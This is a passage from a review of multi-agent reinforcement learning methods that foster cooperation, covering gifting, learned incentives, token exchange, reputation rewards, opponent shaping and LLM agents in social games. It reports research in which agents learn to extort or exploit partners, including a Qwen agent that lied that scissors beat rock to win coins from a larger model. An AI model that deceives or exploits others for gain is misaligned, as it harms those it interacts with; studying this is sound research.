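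These calculations assume that promises are binding. If they aren't, a player decides whether to hand over the promised points after its partner has moved, when doing so can only lower its own score. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for games played once. An agent that gives away g points ends up with g points fewer than if it had given nothing, whatever the others do. No agent therefore gives anything in equilibrium, and the equilibria in which agents don't randomise are the same as in the game without gifts. Like potential-based shaping, voluntary gifts cannot make cooperation stable in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

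In larger groups, each agent would also rather let another agent provide the reward. Suppose giving one of five agents 2.5 points persuades it to clean the river, which brings each of the other four 3 points. Any of the four would gain half a point by giving the reward, but 3 points if another agent gave it. If cleaning brought each of them only 1 point, none would give the reward alone, although cleaning would bring the four of them 4 points in total. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors also contribute to a common good, so agents have the same reason to avoid doing so as they have to avoid cleaning.

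Agents that play a game repeatedly can have a reason to give gifts, just as they can have a reason to cooperate. Wang and colleagues note that a repeated game can have new equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends on receiving gifts.

### Gifts during training

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added an action that lets an agent give reward to others. They found that this greatly improved learning in a game about sharing a resource. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses what the others receive. The giver needs no information about the others' rewards and can stop giving at any time.

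Even if agents stop giving by the end of training, their earlier gifts can affect which equilibrium they reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in stag hunts where agents got 2 points each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, while an agent that hunted alone lost 2, 6 or 10. With either action, an agent could also make a gift of 10 points. The agents were Q-learners with neural networks. Each figure below is the share of 1,024 runs that ended with all agents hunting.

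| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Lone hunter loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Lone hunter loses 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Loses 6, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Loses 6, four agents | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Gifts helped most where agents lost the most by hunting alone, and hurt slightly where they lost the least. Even with gifts, about four pairs in five ended up foraging.

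Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the receiver's risk in hunting. However, in a single round both agents choose at the same time, so a gift adds the same amount to the receiver's reward whether it hunts or forages. Gifts therefore don't change which action is better, and the improvement must come from the course of learning. One possibility is that giving gifts lowers a policy-gradient learner's own average reward early in training. The learner then strengthens any action that does better than this average, which can include hunting even when foraging would bring a higher reward.

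### Agents that learn what to pay for

An ordinary learner has trouble discovering that giving a reward to another agent is worthwhile. The giver loses some of its own reward in the current episode, but the receiver's behaviour changes only after it has updated its policy, often over many episodes. Reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so it counts the giver's loss but not the later benefit.

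Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, addressed this with a design called LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others). Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that sees the other agents' actions and sets a reward for each of them, from zero up to a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and each incentive function hands out rewards.
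2. Each agent updates its policy using its environment reward plus the incentives it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver works out how its own environment return in the new episode would have changed if its incentives had been slightly different, and adjusts them in the direction that raises this return.

The fourth step uses the chain rule. The effect of an incentive on the giver is the change it causes in the receiver's policy, multiplied by the effect of that change on the giver's return. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the giver cooperates with probability q and pays c points for cooperating and d for defecting. The push on the receiver towards cooperation is then

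c − d − (1 + q).

The giver gains 4 − q points, which is always positive, when the receiver switches from defecting to cooperating. The giver therefore keeps raising c and lowering d, and once c − d exceeds 1 + q, the receiver learns to cooperate. For a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation.

The proof ignores the penalty for giving incentives, and the experiments on this game set the weight on that penalty to zero. LIO therefore avoids the second-order free-rider problem here by letting agents give incentives without a penalty. In other games the giver did face a penalty, but it affected only the training of the giver's incentive function and did not reduce the reward that trained its policy. The weight was hard to set because too high a value drove incentives to zero before the agents could learn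 their effects.

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game called Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 point for moving to the lever, so the best total for two agents is 9. LIO agents came close to this total, and to the best total of 8 in a version where two agents must pull the lever for a third. Agents without incentives ended with a negative total. Ordinary learners that could give rewards as an action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

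In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their collective return approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise it. Late in training, however, the apple collector also rewarded shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste, probably because its partner by then cleaned so reliably that distinguishing hits from misses no longer mattered.

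### Incentives that exploit the receiver

The giver's incentive function is trained to increase the giver's own return, which may not benefit the receiver. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learner learned to cooperate and the LIO agent defected. Their environment rewards summed to about −3 per round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection. This is like the one-sided promise, except that the LIO agent gives up none of its own reward. It gets the best payoff in the game and its partner gets the worst. The incentives compensate the partner only in its training reward.

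Whether this is exploitation depends on what the incentives are worth. If they are real transfers, such as money, the cooperator receives compensation. If they are only numbers used in training, the cooperator has learned to accept a loss in return for something of no value in the game.

An agent that offers no incentives of its own therefore risks being exploited, and LIO gives it no way to refuse the ones it receives. Yang and colleagues list the ability to refuse as an open problem. LIO also requires the giver to observe the other agents' actions and to know or estimate their policies, observations and rewards. In Escape Room, a version that estimated its partners' policies from their behaviour also succeeded, but learned more slowly.

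### Thanks and refusals

Other designs replace the learned payment with a fixed rule for exchanging signals. *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping Based on Peer Evaluations* (Hostallero, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used agents' evaluations of one another to reshape their rewards. An agent that ignores the evaluations trains only on its environment reward.

MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), described by Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, lets the receiver reply. After each step, an agent compares its reward plus the discounted value it expects from the next state with the value it expected before the step. If it is no worse off, it sends a token worth x points, normally 1, to the agents near it. Each of them checks whether the token leaves it no worse off as well, and replies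 with +x if so and −x if not. An agent then trains on

environment reward + largest token received + lowest reply received.

Because only the lowest reply counts, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to lower an agent's reward.

In Phan and colleagues' Coin game, agents of different colours collect coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but if it matches another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Suppose an agent takes a coin of its partner's colour and sends the partner a token worth 1 point. Leaving aside changes in expected future reward, the partner is still 1 point worse off, so it replies with −1, which cancels the collector's point from the coin. If the agent had taken a coin of its own colour, the partner would have lost nothing and had no reason to reply with −1.

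In MATE, sending a token does not reduce the sender's reward, and agents do not need to see their neighbours' actions or rewards. The protocol determines whether an agent thanks or refuses. The second-order free-rider problem therefore does not arise while every agent follows the rules, but it can return if an agent's owner is free to change them.

With 20 runs of each method, MATE agents reached mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while agents using two versions of gifting ended in mutual defection. In Coin with four agents, MATE had the highest collective return and the largest share of coins taken by agents of the matching colour. Agents with gifting did worse than agents acting at random. When MATE agents compared each reward with the average so far and ignored expected future rewards, they also ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation therefore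 depended on how agents judged whether they were worse off, not just on the exchange of tokens.

Phan and colleagues then made messages fail. Sending and receiving could each fail separately, with the same probability, for every request and every reply, so at a failure rate of 40% a complete exchange between two agents succeeds only about 13% of the time. In Coin with four agents, MATE's performance began to fall at a failure rate of 10%. Even at 80%, agents of the matching colour collected at least half of the coins, and the average collective return did not become negative. LIO's return fell below that of random play at 80%. In Harvest with twelve agents, MATE held up well to 40% but lost much of its performance at 80%.

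MATE was also tested with an agent that ignored the protocol and trained only on its own environment reward. In Coin with four agents, a single such agent lowered cooperation considerably, though the group still did better than a group without MATE. In Harvest with twelve agents, where messages reach only nearby agents, the agent made no visible difference.

### Punishment used to compete

An agent with the power to punish may use it for its own gain rather than to enforce cooperation. In Phan and colleagues' version of Harvest, agents could fire a beam that put its target out of action for 25 of the 250 steps. The beam could have deterred over-picking, but it also removed a competitor for the apples, whether or not the target had taken too many.

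With twelve agents, groups trained with LIO, gifting or no incentives first improved and then gradually declined. Phan and colleagues attribute this to agents becoming more aggressive and stunning one another to have the apples to themselves. Groups of six were under less pressure, and most methods performed similarly. MATE avoided the decline with twelve agents, although its agents could also stun one another with the beam.

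Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, estimated the payoffs in a two-agent version. When both agents held back, each earned about 0.3. When one stunned its partner and stripped the field, it earned about 0.9 and its partner about −0.01. When both did this, each earned about 0.06. Using the beam was therefore part of defecting. The envious agents that Hughes and colleagues trained did use fines to protect the apples, but their training reward penalised them for falling behind, so they tended to target over-pickers. A selfish agent has no such reason to choose targets by their behaviour.

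### Fixed payments and changing rewards

A fixed payment can be too small or too large. Altmann and colleagues worked out how MATE's tokens change the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators each gain 2x, a lone cooperator gains x, a lone defector loses x, and mutual defection pays the same as before. With the payoffs used so far and a token of 1.5 points, the game becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
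|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Defect | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

With the token, cooperation is the better choice against any partner. Multiplying every payoff in the original game by ten doesn't change the dilemma, but the same token is then too small to resolve it, because an agent gets 33 points for mutual cooperation and 48.5 for defecting against a cooperator.

Tokens that are too large cause other problems. In Coin with four agents, Phan and colleagues tried token values of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and only a value of 1 did better than random play. With larger values, one agent often used its tokens to draw the others away and collect the coins alone. LIO led to a similar pattern in Coin with two agents, where one agent apparently rewarded the other for staying out of its way. In Harvest, a token worth 4 points gave many agents more reward for exchanging tokens than for eating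 apples, so they stopped collecting apples. Their training reward was high even though they earned little from the game itself.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), a method that bases the size of each incentive on the agents' rewards. An agent that is no worse off than it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward over the current stretch of training and sends back the difference. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

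Suppose a player has been defecting against a steady cooperator. It reports 5 points, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −5. The defector's training reward becomes 5 − 5 = 0 and the cooperator's becomes 0 + 5 = 5, so the two have swapped payoffs. Two cooperators still get 3 each and two defectors 1 each, because the differences are zero. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the partner does. The swap still works if every payoff is multiplied by ten or raised by the same amount.

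The swap is complete only when one agent keeps exploiting the other. A defector's training reward is in effect its partner's average, which is close to 3 after a long period of cooperation, so a single defection would earn slightly less than 3 points, about the same as cooperating. The penalty grows as repeated defection lowers the partner's average.

Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, LIO and inequity aversion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coin and Harvest, with 20 runs of 4,000 training rounds for each method. They kept the settings published for the other methods. When rewards did not change, DRIVE and MATE led in Coin and Harvest, with DRIVE slightly ahead in Coin with four agents and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest with twelve. The researchers then changed the scale of all rewards during training in four ways:

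| Change in rewards | Effect on DRIVE |
|---|---|
| Rise steadily to five times their original size | No significant effect |
| Shrink to about 2% of their original size | No significant effect |
| Start at ten times their original size and rise in steps | No significant effect |
| Swing up and down, at times reaching almost zero | Brief dips, then recovery |

MATE withstood only the steady rise, and only in Harvest. In every other case its cooperation fell, sometimes below that of agents without incentives. LIO withstood all four changes in Coin with four agents but did worse in the other games. The payoff table does not explain MATE's failure when rewards shrank. In the table, a large token only makes cooperation more attractive, but in training, as in Harvest, tokens much larger than the game's own rewards can distract agents from the game.

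These tests changed every agent's rewards in the same way. If only one agent's rewards are recorded on a larger scale, the differences no longer measure who gained at whose expense, so DRIVE still needs rewards in a common unit. It also requires agents to reveal their rewards to their neighbours, which MATE does not.

DRIVE's main weakness is that it relies on defectors to report their own rewards. A defector that sends no message keeps its 5 points, and its victim keeps 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent loses the benefits of the exchange, but it has little to lose, because two steady cooperators have differences of zero and gain nothing from exchanging them. If a defector reports its reward, one truthful reply from an exploited neighbour is enough to penalise it, even in a large group. But because the lowest reply counts, one false reply can also penalise an agent that has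 done nothing wrong.

### Reputation as a share of the reward

Agents can also reward one another through reputation. In LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), from Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent scores its neighbours between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the scores it receives, and its training reward is

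(β + (1 − β)P) × environment reward.

With β at 0.6, an agent with the worst reputation trains on 60% of its environment reward and one with the best trains on all of it. Agents must see their neighbours' moves and reputations. They learn how to score much as LIO agents learn what rewards to give, by checking how the neighbours' next policies affect their own results. Giving a score does not itself reduce an agent's reward, but agents incur a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' scores. Other methods train a model to predict what the group will sanction, but in LR2 each agent learns its own way of scoring.

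Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, and each agent chose one move to play against all four of its neighbours. The payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The table shows the share of cooperative moves after training, for two values of the temptation to defect (T) and the payoff for cooperating alone (S).

| Training | T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | T = 1.3, S = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
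| No reputation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agents see reputations, but rewards do not change | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

In the milder dilemma, seeing reputations was almost enough. In the harder one, the agents cooperated only when reputation also affected their reward.

Multiplying the reward according to reputation removes greed, the incentive to exploit a cooperator, but not fear, the incentive to defect to avoid being exploited. At T = 1.3, a defector with no reputation receives a training reward of 0.78 for exploiting a cooperator, while a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 receives 0.9 for mutual cooperation. But cooperating with a defector still earns a negative reward, while defecting against one earns zero. A good reputation makes this loss larger because it multiplies the negative reward. LR2 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, in which an agent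 does best to cooperate only if enough of its neighbours do.

This helps explain why cooperation survived in clusters and why small changes had large effects. In follow-up tests, LR2 reached 0.82 at T = 1.3, probably because a lone cooperator lost slightly more (0.33 points). With a reputation of 0.75, an agent in these tests earns more by cooperating only if at least three of its four neighbours cooperate. At T = 1.37 it needs all four to cooperate, and average cooperation fell to 0.15. With eight neighbours, cooperation almost disappeared at every temptation tested.

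Ren and colleagues also replaced the learned scores with fixed rules. Image scoring gives agents a good reputation for cooperating and a bad one for defecting. Simple standing does the same, but does not penalize defection against an agent with a bad reputation.

| Temptation (T) | LR2 | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 1.33 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
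| 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 1.37 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that fixed rules generally do worse than LR2, especially in harder dilemmas. Their figures support this only in part. Image scoring came within 0.05 of LR2 throughout, and simple standing did better than LR2 in the two hardest cases. LR2's success seems to come mostly from linking reward to reputation, and little from learning how to score.

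Reputation has no effect on an agent that trains only on its environment reward. When 10% of agents trained this way at T = 1.3, average cooperation fell from 0.82 to 0.35, and when 30% did, it fell to zero. Such agents have no reason to stop defecting, and they leave their neighbours with too few cooperators to make cooperating worthwhile.

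## Agents that take account of how others learn

An agent's ordinary moves also affect what its partners learn. If a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma answers defection with defection, a learning partner earns less by defecting and shifts towards cooperation. Unlike an independent learner, a learning-aware agent takes this effect into account, which can give it a selfish reason to cooperate without any change to the environment reward. LIO agents used a similar calculation to set incentives, but here the agents influence each other only through their moves. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other agents are not adversaries.

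### The LOLA update

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first method of this kind. An independent learner changes its policy to raise its return against the partner's current policy, whereas a LOLA agent works out the partner's next learning step and then changes its own policy to raise its return against the partner's updated policy.

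Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ their expected returns, and η the size of the partner's learning step. The LOLA agent changes θ₁ in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains when its partner's policy changes, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how the agent's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns.

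In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's second term gives the agent another reason to defect. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the gradient of its partner's reward with respect to the partner's own probability of cooperating is −(1 + p), so cooperating more makes the partner learn to defect faster. The second term is −η(4 − p), which is negative for every p.

The result changes when the game is repeated and the agent can respond to its partner's last move. Suppose it cooperates with probability a after the partner has cooperated and b after the partner has defected. The partner cooperates with probability q in every round, and both agents maximise their average reward per round. The push on the partner towards cooperation is then

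(4 − q)(a − b) − (1 + p),

where p is how often the agent cooperates overall. The new first part is the partner's reward for cooperating, which grows with the gap between a and b. If both agents cooperate half the time, the partner learns to cooperate more once the gap exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43.

An independent learner has no incentive to create this gap, but a LOLA agent does. The table shows the push on a and b when all the probabilities start at 0.5 and η is 0.1.

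| | Cooperating after cooperation (a) | Cooperating after defection (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary term | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| LOLA term | +1.05 | −1.40 |
| Total | +0.30 | −2.15 |

The agent learns to return cooperation and punish defection, as in tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. If η is below about 0.07, the ordinary term outweighs the LOLA term for a, and the agent at first cooperates less in both situations.

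Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round and pairs of independent learners −1.98. The measured probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for independent learners, although the independent learners' average reward shows that they almost always defected. When the agents estimated the gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

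They also used a version of Coin, where taking a coin of the partner's colour harms the partner. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### What a LOLA agent has to know

A LOLA agent needs its partner's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule to calculate the partner's next learning step. Foerster and colleagues replaced the true parameters with estimates from the partner's observed moves. In Coin, the share of collected coins that were the agent's own colour then fell to about 60%. Observation cannot recover the exact parameters, because many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour.

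LOLA's second derivatives are noisy when agents estimate them from play, and the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out large language models. It also predicts only one step ahead and assumes that the partner follows its plain gradient. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) points out that modern learners use adaptive step sizes, stored experience and exploration bonuses, which all make their updates harder to predict.

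LOLA's assumption about its partner is also wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt to the partner's shaping. *COLA* trains update rules that are consistent with each other, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) makes the update independent of how the policy is parameterised. Both methods still require information about the partner that a separately owned agent would be unlikely to reveal.

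### From extortion to cooperation

An agent can also learn from experience how its actions shape its partner's learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), an agent played a long series of episodes against a partner that updated its policy between episodes. The agent remembered the whole series and trained on its total reward across all episodes. If its early moves taught the partner to cooperate, the agent earned more reward in later episodes, so an ordinary policy gradient could reinforce those moves without second derivatives or access to the partner's parameters.

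Learners usually update on a batch of episodes played in parallel. One move in one episode shifts the partner's next policy only slightly, but the partner then uses that policy in every episode of the next batch. The COALA-PG method therefore credits each move with later rewards from the whole batch. An earlier method, M-FOS, also learns over a series of episodes but gives the current episode too much weight. Agents trained with M-FOS on the same type of network ended up defecting.

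Meulemans and colleagues also explain when learning awareness leads to cooperation. Their explanation starts from extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best reply but gives the extorter most of the benefit. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, an agent can extort by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, and 0 after mutual defection. A partner that always defects ends up with 1 point per round, while one that always cooperates gets about 1.9 and gives the extorter about 3.7.

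When Meulemans and colleagues trained a learning-aware agent against independent learners, it learned to extort them, even if it began by always defecting. When two agents trained this way played each other, they came to cooperate. An agent facing an extorter earns more by cooperating more, so each agent's extortion pushed the other towards cooperation.

Cooperation was most reliable in groups that contained both learning-aware agents and independent learners. The independent learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to abandon constant defection, and encounters between learning-aware agents turned extortion into cooperation. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. These agents update only after a long series of episodes, so none of them could observe another learning, and they had no evidence that their moves could change a partner's policy.

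This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts from its partner's actual policy. After one or a few simulated learning steps, that learner still resembles another LOLA agent, so both pressures are present. After many steps, it has drifted away from the partner's actual policy, and only the pressure to extort remains. In the experiments, LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other and earned low rewards.

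The method also worked in a two-player version of Cleanup in which an agent can temporarily freeze its partner. COALA-PG agents earned more together than agents trained with earlier methods, divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less. When paired with independent learners, they did less of the cleaning.

### Successors that need less information

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, Google, 2026) suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the same dynamics if the partners are varied enough. The researchers trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of each agent's partners were other learners, and half were fixed policies drawn at random. The agents remembered the whole episode but were not told which kind of partner they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under two algorithms,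 one of them a standard method in which each agent maximises its own return.

Agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only with another learner, and also when they trained with the full mixture but received information identifying their partner. Both changes removed the need to work out a partner's strategy during play. Weis and colleagues argue that the ability to do this makes cooperation possible, because an agent that adapts during an episode can be extorted within it. To test this, they first trained an agent only against fixed policies, and it learned to adapt to its partner within an episode. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned to extort it. When two such extorters trained together, they became cooperative.

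The evidence comes from a single matrix game, but it shows that selfish rewards alone do not explain why independent learners fail in that game, since neither the payoffs nor the learning rule had to change.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, had a program search for the learning rule. The resulting rule, DUOS, updates an agent's policy using its record of each match, which includes both players' moves but only that agent's rewards. In tournaments on five games, DUOS had the best average score and the best results against copies of itself.

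DUOS is weaker evidence that self-interest can produce cooperation than these results suggest. In the first stage of the search, 40% of the training consisted of matches between copies of the rule, and each copy was credited with the average of both players' returns, which is a prosocial reward with equal weights. The finished rule uses only the agent's own rewards, but the search had already favoured rules that benefit both players when copies play each other.

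*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets a partner's beliefs instead of its policy. The method improved behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games, but in games with hidden roles the results depended heavily on how accurately the agents estimated the value of each situation.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. In a policy gradient, an action's advantage is the difference between the return it brings and the agent's average return in that situation. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage A₁ with

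A₁(now) + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier steps) × A₂(now),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the added term. This term has the following effect on the probability of an action:

| | Action benefits the partner | Action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction has gone well for the agent | Rises | Falls |
| Interaction has gone badly for the agent | Falls | Rises |

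The derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose the actions that bring it the highest returns. An agent can therefore encourage a helpful action by making sure the partner does well after taking it. The added term works like a prosocial weight that changes with experience. It is positive when the partner has treated the agent well and negative when the partner has treated it badly.

Duque and colleagues proved that the LOLA update has a similar form to Advantage Alignment's under certain conditions, though the latter needs no second derivatives. They also proved that the term Advantage Alignment adds is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so agents already at one stay there. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium, and the method works by changing which equilibrium the agents reach. During training, it needs the partner's advantages, which depend on the partner's rewards.

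In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In a bargaining game, two agents bid for items that one valued at 5 and the other at 1. Ordinary learners bid high for everything. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well together, but selfish agents exploited them, which is the weakness of prosocial rewards described earlier. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always bid the maximum.

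Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a seven-player version of Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0, the method scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. They selected the best of ten training runs, as the rules of an earlier contest allowed, so the score does not measure how reliably the method works. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for more than two agents, which adds a separate term for each other agent.

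### Reciprocators

Zhou, Hong and Kao instead add a reward for reciprocity. Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how much each partner has helped or harmed them. A partner's influence is the Reciprocator's expected return given the partner's action, minus the average over the actions the partner might have taken. After each step,

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on the partner.

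The added reward is the old balance multiplied by the Reciprocator's current influence on the partner. The Reciprocator therefore earns reward for helping the partner when the balance is positive and for harming it when the balance is negative. Returning the influence also brings the balance back towards zero, so neither rewards nor punishments continue indefinitely.

This example uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, counts only immediate rewards, and assumes that each agent has been cooperating half the time. If the Reciprocator defects while its partner cooperates, it gets 5 points instead of an average of 3, so the partner's influence on it is +2. The partner gets 0 instead of an average of 1.5, so the Reciprocator's influence on the partner is −1.5. The balance rises by the difference, 3.5. If the partner cooperates again, the Reciprocator's added reward is +5.25 for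 cooperating and −5.25 for defecting. That gap of 10.5 far outweighs the 2 extra points it would get from the game by defecting.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with LOLA's payoffs, a Reciprocator and an independent learner averaged −1.03 and −1.06, compared with −1.98 for two independent learners. In Coin, two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect coins of their own colour. They earned about 8 points per 32 steps, while LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies had earned about 2.

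Cooperation with an independent learner was less steady when the agents learned from sampled games. The method compares each action with the partner's usual behaviour, so once the partner cooperated predictably, its measured influence fell to almost zero. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the partner. This made the added reward negative, and the partner began to defect more often. These two changes brought the Reciprocator back to cooperation, and the cycle repeated.

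Reciprocators train on an added reward as well as the environment reward, so their cooperation is not evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that giving both agents the added reward may in effect turn the dilemma into a cooperative game, but they argue that the reward encourages reciprocity instead of cooperation for its own sake. The result is most informative when only one agent receives the added reward, because its partner then learns to cooperate from the game's payoffs alone.

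### Language models trained against each other

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether the cooperative habits of language models survive reinforcement learning. They used three games:

- a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it
- Split No-Comm, where two agents bid for hats, books and balls whose values to each agent are public
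- Trust-and-Split, where two agents exchange messages and then bid for coins

In Trust-and-Split, each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents do best overall if they report their hands honestly and give all the coins to the one that values them more.

The researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. Every model became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff began above the level for mutual defection and fell towards it. In the bidding games, only the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play, so there was less cooperation to lose. In Trust-and-Split, the agents honestly reported their hands and then tried to take all the coins.

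Advantage Alignment produced a different result in most runs with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows average rewards per round over eight runs. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents were models trained on their own reward, and the cooperative agents were models trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

| First agent / second agent | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
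|---|---|---|
| Greedy / greedy | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment / same | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Cooperative / greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment / greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment / cooperative | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

Pairs of Advantage Alignment agents earned more than pairs of greedy agents, and an Advantage Alignment agent lost little against a greedy one. Pairs trained on summed rewards earned even more in Trust-and-Split, 49.9 points each, but were easy to exploit. Instructions to play like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the bidding games.

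Piche and colleagues then trained a selfish Qwen agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit the larger model in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. When a selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned it the most.

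In ablations, removing the added term by setting β to zero made the agents greedy in all three games, even though they still trained against earlier versions of themselves. In Split No-Comm, agents trained with the term but without those earlier versions also became greedy.

The correction does not yet work reliably. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo3 7B Instruct broke down and produced malformed text. The experiments also cover only two-player games. The finding that ordinary training makes models greedy has stronger support, since it holds across several model families.

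### Exploitation and escape in matrix games

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) studied a language model that learns to shape another one. Both agents were copies of the small model Gemma-2-2b-it. They played five episodes of 20 rounds each. The shaper's partner, an independent learner, updated its policy after every episode, while the shaper updated only after all five, to maximise its total reward. The shaper's prompt gave the last round's moves and a count of earlier outcomes, so it could infer how its partner was changing.

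| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper / independent learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 / 1.00 | 3.96 / 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 / 0.03 | 0.99 / −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.98 / 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 / 1.30 | 3.96 / 3.96 |

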